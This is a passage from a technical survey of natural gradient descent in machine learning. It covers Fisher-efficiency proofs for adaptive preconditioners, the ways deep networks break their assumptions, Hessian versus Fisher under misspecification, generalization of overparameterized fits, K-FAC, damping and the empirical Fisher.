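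The estimated F can even work better than the exact one. With 100 independent Gaussian inputs of variance one, F is the identity matrix. If Amari's rule uses this exact F with steps of 1/k, the mean squared error left over from the starting point grows about 3 billion times over the first 100 examples, before it begins to shrink as 1/k². Recursive least squares has no such explosion, because Sₖ already contains the current input, and an unusually large input therefore shortens its own step. After 1,000 examples, its mean squared error is 0.111, compared with a Cramér-Rao limit of 0.1. (With the exact F, steps of 1/(k + 100) would also prevent the explosion.)

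### Proofs for other models

In most other models, F depends on the parameters, so a running estimate mixes values from different stages of training. Bottou and LeCun's 2005 proof allows for this if the preconditioner converges to H⁻¹ and the parameters stay in a convex region.

Leluc and Portier (2020), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Conditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved more generally that if a preconditioner computed from past examples converges to some matrix C with probability one, the parameters have the same limiting distribution as if training had used C from the start. If C is H⁻¹ and the steps are 1/k, the limiting covariance is H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/k, which is the best possible. In a realizable problem H equals F, so a running estimate that converges to F makes the method Fisher-efficient.

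The estimate can converge arbitrarily slowly. With C = H⁻¹ and steps of 1/k, the noise from every example ends up with the same weight, as in a running average. If the preconditioner is poor for the first 10,000 of a million examples, only 1% of the noise has the wrong weight, and this share shrinks as training continues. Leluc and Portier point out that not requiring a particular rate also avoids a circular argument, since the preconditioner's convergence rate usually depends on that of the parameters.

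The original adaptive method with a constant ε does not satisfy the condition, because F̂ never stops fluctuating. The resulting increase in the number of examples needed can be small. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, it is a fraction of roughly nε/2, which is 5% for n = 100 parameters and ε = 0.001.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation such methods need. Leluc and Portier's method takes on the order of n³ operations per step if it inverts an estimated Hessian each time. The online inverse-Hessian method of Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues needs on the order of n², but their efficiency proof covers only the averaged parameters. Averaging is harder to analyse when the preconditioner keeps changing, because the differences that cancelled in pairs for a fixed B no longer cancel. *When Does Dynamic Preconditioning Preserve the Polyak-Ruppert CLT?* (2026) addresses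 this problem.

*An hybrid stochastic Newton algorithm for logistic regression* (Bercu, Fredes and Gbaguidi, 2025) presents an algorithm that needs no averaging. In logistic regression, the model predicts a probability p for a label y of 0 or 1, and the Fisher information for one input x is p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The empirical Fisher has (p − y)² in place of p(1 − p). The algorithm uses a weighted mix of the two. The weights do not affect the limit because both versions average to H at the true parameters.

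With all the weight on p(1 − p), the algorithm would be Ollivier's Kalman filter. The new theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires some weight, however small, on the empirical part, (p − y)². Earlier proofs for the Kalman filter case had to truncate the estimate artificially. The empirical part probably helps because it is large when the model makes a confident mistake. If the model predicts 0.999 and the label is 0, p(1 − p) is only 0.001, while (p − y)² is 0.998, which makes the next steps much smaller.

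Bercu and colleagues also proved that the excess losses over the first k examples add up to about (n/2) ln k, as the formula n/(2k) for an efficient method implies. In simulations with 10 to 200 inputs, the mixture always came close to the better of the two pure versions or beat it. But they adjusted the weights to the number of inputs, putting almost all the weight on the empirical part with 10 or 50 inputs and only 10% with 200, so the comparison favours the mixture. On two real data sets they put almost no weight on the empirical part, and the results were very close to those of the pure version without it.

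*Complexity reduction in online stochastic Newton methods with potential O(Nd) total cost* (Godichon-Baggioni, Portier and Sallé, 2026) describes the method that needs the least computation of these. At each step, the method computes only a few randomly chosen columns of the Hessian and corrects the corresponding rows and columns of the estimated inverse. With one column per step and batches of n examples, the time per example is proportional to n, as for plain gradient descent. Leluc and Portier's theorem then implies that the method is statistically efficient without averaging.

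This saving delays the estimate of the inverse, because the method updates only one column per step. One of their tests has 1,000 parameters and takes 10,000 steps to process ten million examples, so the method updates each column only about ten times. Steps of 1/k also make progress slow when the starting point is poor, so they recommend larger steps with averaging in that case.

The following table compares the conditions and costs. Apart from recursive least squares, all the proofs also require a positive definite H.

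| Method | Main assumptions | Averaging needed? | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive least squares | Linear model | No | n² |
| Leluc and Portier | Smooth loss with a single stationary point, not necessarily convex | No | n³ with direct inversion |
| Online inverse Hessian (Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues) | Convex loss with a single minimum, bounded Hessian that changes smoothly near it | Yes | n² |
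| Hybrid method (Bercu and colleagues) | Logistic regression, correct model, bounded inputs | No | n² |
| Random columns (Godichon-Baggioni and colleagues) | Convex loss with a single minimum, bounded second derivatives on average | No | n with batches of n examples |

All of these methods store a matrix with n² entries, including the one whose running time is proportional to n.

### Convergence rates are weaker than efficiency

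A convergence rate describes how fast the error shrinks but does not determine the constant factor. Steps of 2/k, for instance, give the same rate as steps of 1/k but need a third more examples to reach the same error. A proof of efficiency therefore has to establish the limiting covariance.

*Inversion-Free Natural Gradient Descent on Riemannian Manifolds* (Draca, Matsubara and Tran, 2026) extends the adaptive method to parameters that lie on a curved space, but proves only a convergence rate. Using such a space can remove redundant parameters that would make F singular. For example, many different sets of basis vectors describe the same plane, but on a suitable curved space each plane is a single point. After each step, the algorithm has to carry the estimated inverse to the new point before adding the next example.

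If the parameters converge and F and H are positive definite at the limit, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as log k / k^α, where α, the step-size exponent, is between ⅔ and 1. This bound shrinks more slowly than 1/k. Averaging might reach the 1/k rate, but Draca and colleagues leave it to future work.

Godichon-Baggioni, Nguyen and Tran (2024), in *Natural Gradient Variational Bayes without Fisher Matrix Analytic Calculation and Its Inversion*, prove that the averaged version of the corresponding method for flat parameter spaces is asymptotically efficient. They use it for variational Bayes, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one. The noise there comes largely from random samples that the computer draws, so efficiency mainly saves computation rather than data.

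### Which conditions deep networks fail

These proofs resolve Martens's objection for regular models that meet the conditions in the table. A method can estimate F from the same examples as the parameters and still be as accurate in the limit as one given F in advance. Deep networks fail several of these conditions, even when the model is correct and no data is repeated.

Leluc and Portier do not require convexity, but they do require the gradient of the expected loss to be zero at exactly one point. Neural networks violate this requirement because swapping two hidden units turns one minimum into another. Leluc and Portier suggest that their theory could be extended to several isolated stationary points, which might deal with such copies. In a ReLU network, however, rescaling the weights turns each minimum into a continuous curve of minima, so the minima are not isolated. H is also zero in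 the direction of the curve, so it is not positive definite.

The proofs also require a limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere in the parameter space. Even a very small network can violate this requirement. If it multiplies its input of 1 by w₁ and then w₂, and the correct output is 1, the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)². Its second derivative with respect to w₁ is w₂², which has no upper limit.

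The proofs also require the preconditioner to converge, which is difficult while the network is still changing. An equal-weighted average of past contributions can converge, but Martens reports that it tends not to work well in practice because it keeps information from outdated parameters. A moving average that forgets old examples usually works better for most of training, but it never fully converges.

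These methods are impractical for large networks in any case, because the matrix is too big. With a billion parameters, F has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up about 4 million terabytes. Practical methods replace F with a much smaller approximation, such as the Kronecker-factored estimates used in deep learning. These approximations generally do not converge to F, however much data they use. So even if the other conditions held, Leluc and Portier's theorem would usually give a larger error than the Cramér-Rao limit, unless the method also averaged its parameters.

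## From 2014: wrong models, repeated data and networks that fit every example

Amari's theorem also assumes that the problem is realizable, and Martens points out that this can fail in two opposite ways. The model may be too weak to reproduce the data distribution, in which case F⁻¹ may no longer be the best preconditioner. Or it may be strong enough to fit a finite training set exactly, including its noise, so that a falling training loss no longer means better predictions on new data.

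### When H and F differ

Take a network with one output f(x, θ), trained by squared error. Differentiating the loss ½(y − f)² twice gives

∇²L = ∇f ∇fᵀ − (y − f) ∇²f.

The average of the first term is F, because squared error assumes noise of variance one. Therefore

H − F = −E[ (y − f) ∇²f ].

The difference is minus the average of the residual times the second derivative of the output, ∇²f. Since ∇²f does not depend on the label, only the average label for each input matters. The difference therefore vanishes if the network predicts the right mean for every input, even if the model's noise distribution is wrong. It also vanishes if the output is linear in the parameters, because ∇²f is then zero, however bad the predictions are.

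The same formula holds for cross-entropy if the network's outputs are canonical, meaning that the log-likelihood depends on the label only through its product with the outputs. For a classifier, the canonical outputs are the raw scores, before the exponentials that turn them into probabilities. In the earlier coin example, H and F differed at p = 0.9 (50.6 and 11.1) because the probability p is not a canonical parameter. With the log-odds as the parameter, both are 0.09, whatever the coin's true bias.

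Dropping the residual term from H leaves the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which is based on a linear approximation of the network in its parameters but keeps the exact curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. Martens shows that this matrix equals F whenever the network's outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family.

Even if H equals F, the error covariance need not be F⁻¹/k. Suppose we fit a linear regression assuming noise of variance 1, but the real variance is 4. Natural gradient descent still uses the best preconditioner, H⁻¹, but the gradient noise covariance is 4F, so the error covariance is 4F⁻¹/k. If the real variance is ¼, the error covariance is F⁻¹/(4k). This doesn't violate the Cramér-Rao bound, because F is calculated from the assumed noise, and the real data contain four times as much information.

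### The cost of the wrong preconditioner

Estimating the position of a point on a plane shows what happens when H and F differ. Suppose that each measurement of the point has noise of variance one in both coordinates, and that the model places the point on a circle of radius 1, with the angle as the only parameter. The point is actually at a distance R from the centre, so no angle is correct unless R is 1. The best angle is the point's true direction from the centre.

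The model's prediction moves one unit along the circle for each radian, so F is 1. At the best angle, the residual points outwards with length R − 1, and the second derivative of the prediction points inwards with length 1. The formula above then gives H = 1 + (R − 1) = R.

Write H = hF, so that h equals R here. Natural gradient descent with steps of 1/k then behaves as if its steps were h times the right size. Its error variance exceeds the best attainable one by the factor for a mis-set step,

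h² / (2h − 1).

| Distance R, equal to h | Best attainable variance | Natural gradient, steps of 1/k | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25/k | 0.33/k | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1/k | 1/k | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.8/k | 5/k | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 4/k | falls as log k / k | grows without limit |
| 0.3 | 11/k | falls as k^(−0.6) | grows without limit |

With R = 0.3, reducing the squared error a hundredfold takes about 2,150 times as many examples, compared with 100 times as many for the best method.

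In one dimension, a larger step removes most of the excess variance. With R = 0.6 and steps of 2/k, the variance is only 3% above the minimum. With many parameters, h can differ between directions, but averaging the iterates still gives the best limiting covariance.

Replacing F with H would create other problems early in training. H can have negative eigenvalues, and in those directions the quadratic model predicts that the loss will keep falling forever. This prediction must eventually fail, because the usual losses cannot fall below zero. Martens also suggests that the residual term is unstable, since its sign can change whenever a prediction crosses its label. In a small batch, positive and negative curvature from different examples can cancel in H but not in F, which makes F easier to estimate.

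Aleksandar Botev and colleagues observed in 2017 that in ReLU networks, the entries of H within each layer equal those of the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix wherever H exists. The residual term can therefore change only the entries that link different layers.

### What repeated examples can teach

When a large network fits every label in its training set exactly, the residuals are zero, so H again equals F on that set. But each example's gradient is also zero, so the gradient noise vanishes. Squared error still corresponds to a model with noise of variance one, even though the training labels now equal the predictions. If the network also estimates the noise variance, that estimate can approach zero during training, and F then grows without limit.

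Without gradient noise, the step size does not have to shrink, so the training loss can fall exponentially instead of as 1/k. The Cramér-Rao bound still limits accuracy on new data, because the parameters approach the best fit to the training examples, which itself has estimation error.

For example, a linear regression might have 100 parameters, 1,000 training examples, Gaussian inputs and noise of variance one. If F is computed from the training inputs, one natural gradient step of size one on the whole training set reaches the least-squares fit. The average training loss of this fit is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for the true parameters, and its loss on new data is 0.556. Plain gradient descent may need thousands of steps, but it reaches the same fit and therefore the same loss on new data.

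The k in n/(2k) therefore has to count distinct examples. If someone trains on these 1,000 examples for 10,000 single-example steps and sets k to 10,000, the formula gives an excess loss of 0.005, but the data only support about 0.05.

Amari, Ba and colleagues note in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) that in online learning, where every example is new, efficient optimisation leads directly to good predictions. This was the original justification for natural gradients. With a fixed training set, a method that fits the data faster does not necessarily predict better on new examples.

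### Convergence in very wide networks

Amari's proof assumes that the parameters reach the optimum. Nobody has proved this in general for ordinary networks, but proofs exist for networks with very many hidden units. *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Martens and Grosse, 2019) gave the first such proof for natural gradient descent in nonlinear networks.

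Let u be the vector of the network's outputs on N training examples, y the vector of labels, and J the matrix whose rows are the gradients of those outputs. With squared error, F computed on the training inputs is JᵀJ/N. If there are more parameters than examples, F has no inverse, so Zhang and colleagues use its pseudo-inverse. The update becomes

θ ← θ − α Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(u − y).

A small change d in the parameters changes the outputs by about Jd. This update therefore changes u by −α(u − y), which reduces every residual by the same fraction. Under plain gradient descent the change is −(α/N) JJᵀ(u − y), so the residuals shrink slowly along eigenvectors of JJᵀ with small eigenvalues.

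This argument is rigorous if the rows of J are linearly independent at the start of training, so that JJᵀ has an inverse, and if J changes little within a certain distance of the starting parameters. Then, for a small enough constant step size α, the training loss after t steps is at most (1 − α)ᵗ times its initial value.

Zhang and colleagues prove that both conditions hold, with high probability, for a two-layer ReLU network with random Gaussian weights in the first layer and random output weights of +1 or −1. Only the first layer is trained. The inputs must have length one, and no two may be parallel.

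The network must also be extremely wide. The required width grows as N⁴/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ in the limit of infinite width and is at most ½. For 1,000 examples, this is at least 16 trillion hidden units, ignoring constants and factors that depend on the scale of the initial weights and the allowed probability of failure. With enough width, α can be close to 1, whereas earlier proofs for gradient descent allowed only steps of order 1/N. These limits reflect what researchers could prove about each method, so the difference in actual speed may be smaller.

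Real networks may need far less width than the proof requires. Zhang and colleagues plotted how a natural gradient step changes the outputs of networks with two hidden layers on images of the digits 4 and 9. The outputs moved almost straight towards the labels, as the theory predicts, when each layer had 6,000 units, but the match was worse with 100.

Karakida and Osawa (2020), in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to deep networks. They let the width go to infinity, draw every weight from a standard Gaussian and divide each layer's weighted sums by the square root of the previous layer's width. Training then hardly changes each weight, and the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. In this "lazy regime", exact natural gradient descent with squared error and a step size of one fits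 all the training labels in a single step.

Several approximations of F do equally well in this limit if one rescales the step size. One of them ignores all interactions between layers and needs steps L times smaller in a network with L layers. Keeping the interactions between neighbouring layers can do worse, because the approximate matrix has no inverse for certain depths. In a five-layer network, training diverged as the damping went to zero, while a four-layer network trained well.

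Later papers relax some of these conditions:

- *Convergence Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) covers wide two-layer networks that learn to satisfy differential equations. The convergence rate depends neither on the number of examples nor on the smallest eigenvalue.
- *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024) also covers networks with fewer parameters than examples.
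- *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) proves exponential convergence at a fixed, finite width for a method of the Gauss-Newton type.
- *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit* (2026) splits the error into a part due to finite width and a part that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

Outside the lazy regime, guarantees are weaker even for plain gradient descent. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK* (2026) assumes only one very wide block near the output, but it proves just that training gets close to a stationary point, which need not be a global minimum.

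Amari's theorem assumes that the parameters approach the minimum of the expected loss, but the proofs for networks that fit every label show only that the training loss reaches zero. If a network has more parameters than examples, many parameter settings fit the training set perfectly, and most of them may predict new data badly.

### Which perfect fit a method finds

Karakida and Osawa derive that, in the infinite-width limit, exact natural gradient descent with F computed on the training inputs ends with the same parameters as plain gradient descent. The two methods therefore make identical predictions on new data, even if one takes a single step and the other takes thousands.

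The simplest case is a linear model with two parameters and one training example, whose input is (1, 2) and whose label is 5. Any parameters with θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fit it. Starting from zero, gradient descent can only move along the input, so it ends at (1, 2). Natural gradient descent with the pseudo-inverse of this example's F also moves along the input and ends at the same point.

The result changes if F comes from the whole population of inputs. Suppose that the two input components have mean zero and variances of 1 and 4, and are uncorrelated. F⁻¹ then turns the direction (1, 2) into (1, ½), and natural gradient descent ends at (2.5, 1.25). This is also a perfect fit, but it makes different predictions:

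| True parameters | Squared error on new inputs, gradient descent | Squared error on new inputs, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 4.5 |
| (5, 0) | 32 | 12.5 |
| (0, 0), so that the label is pure noise | 17 | 12.5 |

Gradient descent and natural gradient descent can find different perfect fits, and neither is always better. Gradient descent finds the one with the smallest parameters, while natural gradient descent with the population Fisher matrix F finds the one whose predictions are smallest on average.

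Amari and colleagues analyzed the general case for linear regression with more parameters than examples. They let both numbers go to infinity at a fixed ratio and trained the model with each method until it fit every label. The error on new data then has two parts. The variance comes from fitting label noise, and the bias is the error that would remain if the labels had no noise.

They proved that the population F gives the lowest variance of any preconditioner in a broad class. If there are γ times as many parameters as examples, this minimum variance is the noise variance divided by γ − 1. The preconditioner that gives the lowest bias depends on the true parameters, which are usually unknown. Gradient descent has the lowest bias if the true parameters are about equally large in all directions, and natural gradient descent has the lowest bias if they are largest in the directions in which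 the inputs vary least.

To see the size of these effects, suppose that there are twice as many parameters as examples, and that half of the input directions have 20 times the variance of the others. The formulas of Amari and colleagues then give:

| Source of error | Gradient descent | Natural gradient, population F |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | 2.35 | 1 |
| Bias as a share of the signal, true parameters equally large in all directions | 21% | 50% |
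| Bias as a share of the signal, true parameters largest where the inputs vary least | 117% | 50% |

The signal is the average squared value of the noise-free labels, so a bias of 117% is worse than always predicting zero. If the true parameters are equally large in all directions, natural gradient descent predicts better only when the noise variance is more than about 21% of the signal.

Natural gradient descent compares better with ordinary gradient descent when the model is too weak to represent the labels fully. The part of the labels that the model cannot represent acts much like extra noise, and natural gradient descent is less sensitive to noise. Amari and colleagues prove this for labels that also depend on inputs the model does not see, and simulations with a quadratic target show the same pattern.

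Early stopping can favour gradient descent, because the variance grows throughout training. Damping moves the solution towards that of gradient descent, and at some noise levels an intermediate amount gives better predictions than either extreme.

Natural gradient descent has the advantage in variance only when it uses the population F, which usually requires collecting extra unlabeled inputs. If F is computed from the training inputs, natural gradient descent reaches the same solution as gradient descent. The extra inputs contain no information about the true parameters, but they affect which of the many perfect fits the method finds.

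Preconditioning can also reach the same error on new data as gradient descent in fewer steps. Amari and colleagues show this for kernel regression, a linear method that can have infinitely many parameters. With suitable damping and early stopping, preconditioned descent achieves the best possible rate in about log N steps, where N is the number of training examples. Gradient descent achieves the same rate, but its number of steps grows as a power of N. If that power is ⅔, a million examples take gradient descent about 10,000 steps and preconditioned descent about 14, ignoring constant factors.

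### Tests on neural networks

The results of small network experiments matched the linear theory quite well. Amari and colleagues trained two-layer student networks on images, with labels from a teacher network, and estimated F from 100,000 unlabelled images. In one experiment, with 80 hidden units and 1,024 labelled examples, both natural gradient descent and ordinary gradient descent got worse as label noise increased, but gradient descent got worse faster. Natural gradient descent also did better when the teacher was a deeper network that had trained for long enough, which made its function harder for the student to represent. With fewer unlabelled images, the results of natural gradient descent moved closer to those of gradient descent, as the theory predicts.

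Larger experiments usually approximate F and add damping, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in predictions. Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024) avoided both in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* by using reversible networks, in which each layer's input can be recovered from its output. With this structure, an exact Gauss-Newton step takes little more computation than a gradient step. For squared error, the Gauss-Newton step is a natural gradient step.

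On two standard image data sets, with networks of up to 147 million parameters, the method predicted poorly. With small batches, even the training loss soon stopped improving, because each step fitted its own batch too closely and did little to reduce the loss on the others. The networks' internal representations hardly changed from their random starting values, so training had stayed in the lazy regime.

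This is strong evidence against using exact steps from small batches, but it does not test Amari's theorem, which requires F to be an average over all inputs and the steps to shrink as 1/k. Buffelli and colleagues compute the curvature from the same batch as the gradient, so a large step can fit that batch's noise exactly. They also replace the pseudo-inverse with another inverse. They prove that this barely changes the loss on the examples being fitted, but it could change predictions for other inputs.

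*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) also reports fast fitting together with poor prediction. It first explains the speed in the lazy regime, where gradient descent reduces the error along each eigenvector of JJᵀ at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue λ. With damping μ, the Gauss-Newton rate is λ/(λ + μ). For eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, the gradient descent rates differ by a factor of 10,000, while the Gauss-Newton rates with μ = 0.1 differ by a factor of about 11.

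They then studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. Gauss-Newton steps shortened this delay in a small Transformer trained on modular addition. But accuracy on new examples stalled at 45%, even with more Gauss-Newton steps, while Adam, a popular optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size, reached 100%.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the method stays too close to the lazy regime to learn useful features. This fits Karakida and Osawa's result, since networks trained with exact natural gradients and with gradient descent should predict equally well as long as they behave like linear models. The gap would then come from what networks trained with gradient descent and Adam learn after leaving that regime. The method may stay near the lazy regime because the gradients are small once the network fits the training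 labels, so the features change little after that.

Switching methods partway through training recovered the lost accuracy. On images of handwritten digits, 2,000 damped Gauss-Newton steps followed by 20,000 steps of a version of Adam did at least as well on new images as first-order training alone. The tasks were small, and Jiang and colleagues did not study how the amount of training data affects the delay.

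Natural gradients do not always lead to worse predictions. *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients* (Dash, Abdi and colleagues, 2026) combines an approximate natural gradient with a penalty on large gradients, which favours flatter regions of the loss. On vision and language tasks, its methods trained faster and predicted better than stochastic gradient descent, a version of Adam and an approximate natural gradient method without the penalty. The last comparison suggests that the penalty at least partly explains the better predictions. In two of the methods, the penalty takes the form of damping, which makes the steps more like those of gradient descent.

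## From 2015: the approximations of the Fisher matrix used in deep networks

Nobody inverts the exact F of a large network. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so the block of F for this layer alone has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 1,100 terabytes, and inverting the block would take on the order of 5 × 10²¹ operations.

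Practical methods therefore replace F with something much smaller.

### K-FAC

The best-known approximation of the Fisher matrix is Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. It uses the structure of a layer's gradient. The layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W to get s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weight from input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ, so the gradient with respect to W is the outer product gaᵀ.

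Each entry of F is the average product of two such gradients. K-FAC averages the inputs and the output gradients separately:

E[ aⱼ aₗ gᵢ gₘ ] ≈ E[ aⱼ aₗ ] E[ gᵢ gₘ ].

This is exact if the products of inputs are statistically independent of the products of gradients. The layer's block of F then becomes the Kronecker product A ⊗ G, where A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. This is a large matrix made up of copies of G, each multiplied by one entry of A. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ G⁻¹, so the step for the layer is

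ΔW = −α G⁻¹ (∇h) A⁻¹,

where ∇h is the layer's gradient written as a matrix of the same shape as W. The method never has to build the large matrix. For the example layer, inverting A and G takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, and together they need only twice as much storage as the weights themselves:

| Approximation of the layer's block | Entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact block) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1,100 TB |
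| One exact block per output unit | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 275 GB |
| K-FAC | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 134 MB |
| Diagonal only | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 67 MB |

Unit-wise methods, which keep a separate block for the weights entering each unit, came before K-FAC. Nicolas Le Roux and colleagues proposed one in 2008 that used the empirical Fisher, and Ollivier proposed one in 2013 that used F. Tom Heskes had already used Kronecker factors in 2000.

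The simplest version of K-FAC also sets to zero all entries of F that link different layers. A more elaborate version keeps the links between neighbouring layers in the inverse. In Martens and Grosse's experiments, the elaborate version typically made 25% to 40% more progress per step, but each step took longer. They concluded that the simpler version was probably better.

### How accurate the factors are

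K-FAC's independence assumption holds exactly for linear regression, because g is the noise, which does not depend on the input. It does not hold in most networks. Martens and Grosse express the resulting error in terms of third- and fourth-order cumulants, which measure interactions among three or four variables and are zero for Gaussian variables. In a small network trained to classify digits, K-FAC captured the coarse structure of F.

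The assumption can fail badly in a classifier with a single weight w. If the model predicts the probability p of one of two classes from an input x, then F is E[x² p(1 − p)], while K-FAC uses E[x²] E[p(1 − p)]. Large inputs make the model more confident, so p(1 − p) is small when x² is large. With w = 1 and inputs that are 1 or 4 with equal probability, F is 0.24 but K-FAC's value is 0.91.

K-FAC's steps are then only about a quarter of the right size. As shown for Amari's theorem, the squared error no longer falls as 1/k when the steps are less than half the right size. With steps of 1/k, reducing the squared error a hundredfold would take about 6,300 times as many examples, and better estimates of A and G would not help.

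Ignoring the links between layers has a similar effect. Suppose two parameters in different layers each have Fisher information 1, and the entry of F that links them is 0.3. With steps of 1/k, the method needs 14% more examples to reach the same excess loss if it drops this entry. If the entry is 0.5 or more, dropping it makes the excess loss fall more slowly than 1/k.

K-FAC keeps some of the invariance of natural gradient descent. Without damping, it follows the same path after any fixed, invertible linear change to a layer's inputs or outputs. Replacing logistic sigmoid units with tanh units, for instance, makes no difference if the starting networks are equivalent. A step of the simpler version is the same as an ordinary gradient step in a network transformed so that the activities and gradients within each layer are uncorrelated and have variance one.

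### Running averages and the first experiments

Martens and Grosse estimate A and G as they train. For G, they draw one label per input from the model and run backpropagation a second time. They weight all batches equally for the first 20 steps. After that, each new batch gets a weight of 5%, so the influence of older batches fades. They recompute the inverses every 20 steps.

They tested K-FAC on three deep autoencoders, networks that compress images and then reconstruct them. It needed orders of magnitude fewer steps than stochastic gradient descent with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) and took much less computing time. But without momentum, K-FAC was not significantly faster than this baseline.

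These experiments measured speed, not how well the method used its data. Martens and Grosse reported errors on the training set, and K-FAC's batches grew from 1,000 examples to the full training set over the first 500 steps. Averaging the parameters did not help K-FAC there and hurt it slightly, because the large batches had already removed much of the noise.

*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) describes an extension to convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. This extension needs further assumptions, for example that the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated.

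K-FAC's factors take up a lot of memory, and inverting them is numerically unstable in the low-precision arithmetic common in modern training. *Structured Inverse-Free Natural Gradient Descent* (Lin, Dangel and colleagues, 2023) points out both problems and proposes a version that avoids the inversion. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) adds that the factors and their inverses still take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters.

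### Damping

Natural gradient descent takes its longest steps in the flattest directions, where F is small. Martens explains why this is risky. Gradient descent in effect assumes the same high curvature in every direction, which is usually a cautious guess. A second-order method uses estimates that may be accurate at the current parameters but far too low at the end of a long step. Damping limits these steps by adding a multiple μ of the identity matrix:

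d = −α (F + μI)⁻¹ ∇h.

Along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue f, the damped step divides the gradient by f + μ. If f is much larger than μ, the result is nearly the natural gradient step. If f is much smaller, the divisor is about μ, and the result is nearly plain gradient descent with step size α/μ. Damped natural gradient descent therefore acts like plain gradient descent in the flat directions, where natural gradients were supposed to help most.

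In a realizable problem with steps of 1/k, constant damping multiplies the number of examples needed in each direction by f²/(f² − μ²):

| Eigenvalue f | Step, relative to natural gradient | Examples needed, relative to no damping |
|---|---|---|
| 10μ | 91% | 1.01 |
| 2μ | 67% | 1.33 |
| 1.1μ | 52% | 5.8 |
| μ or less | 50% or less | 1/k rate lost |

Damping that shrinks to zero avoids this loss. Martens and Grosse start with μ = 150 and adjust it every five steps by comparing the actual fall in the objective with the fall predicted by a quadratic model. They reduce μ by about 23% if the actual fall is more than three quarters of the predicted fall, and increase μ if it is less than a quarter. Near an optimum, the quadratic model becomes accurate, so μ should shrink towards zero and leave the limit unaffected.

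Martens and Grosse found that ordinary damping was not enough for K-FAC. Because K-FAC's curvature is itself inaccurate, the damping term μ had to be so large that it outweighed the small eigenvalues. They therefore used K-FAC only for the direction d of the step and set its length with the exact F on the current batch. This is practical because it requires only the number dᵀFd, not the whole matrix.

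They also damp each factor separately, replacing A ⊗ G with

(A + π√μ I) ⊗ (G + (√μ/π) I),

where π balances the sizes of the two factors. They introduced this mainly because it is easy to invert, but it often worked better than adding μI to the product, for reasons they called "somewhat mysterious".

### What goes wrong with the empirical Fisher

Many methods estimate the Fisher matrix using the observed labels instead of labels drawn from the model, because ordinary training already computes the gradients for them. Kunstner and colleagues argue that this convenience doesn't justify the choice, since drawing one label per input from the model takes about as much computation.

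With squared error and one output f, the two matrices are

F = E[ ∇f ∇fᵀ ] and empirical Fisher = E[ r² ∇f ∇fᵀ ],

where r is the residual, the difference between prediction and label. The empirical Fisher therefore grows with the errors, even when the curvature stays the same. Suppose we estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance one and start 10 units away from it. F is 1, so a natural gradient step of size one on the full data reaches the sample mean immediately. The empirical Fisher is about 101, so the same step covers only about 0.1 units.

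The opposite problem occurs when a network fits all its training labels. The residuals are then close to zero, so the empirical Fisher nearly vanishes, while F generally does not. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the empirical Fisher can then produce very large steps.

Kunstner and colleagues also compared the two matrices on three small data sets. The empirical Fisher worked well on one. On another, its steps had the correct direction but poor lengths. On the third, which involved predicting house prices, some of its steps pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient.

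Defenders of the empirical Fisher argue that it approaches F near the minimum. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this requires both a model that can represent the true distribution of the data and enough data for the model's size. In their logistic regression examples, the two matrices differed at the minimum when the model could not represent that distribution, even with a lot of data. Those misspecified models still classified at least 85% of examples correctly, compared with 73% for a correctly specified model on its own data, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the matrices agree.

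A wrong noise variance alone can slow natural gradient descent when the empirical Fisher replaces F. In the earlier regression with noise of variance 4 instead of the assumed 1, the empirical Fisher is four times as large as F, and the method with steps of 1/k no longer converges at the 1/k rate.

### An improved empirical Fisher

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, identified another problem that arises when the gradient and the empirical Fisher come from the same batch. If the model has more parameters than the batch has examples, a step with little damping lowers the loss on every example in the batch by about the same amount, including those the model already fits well.

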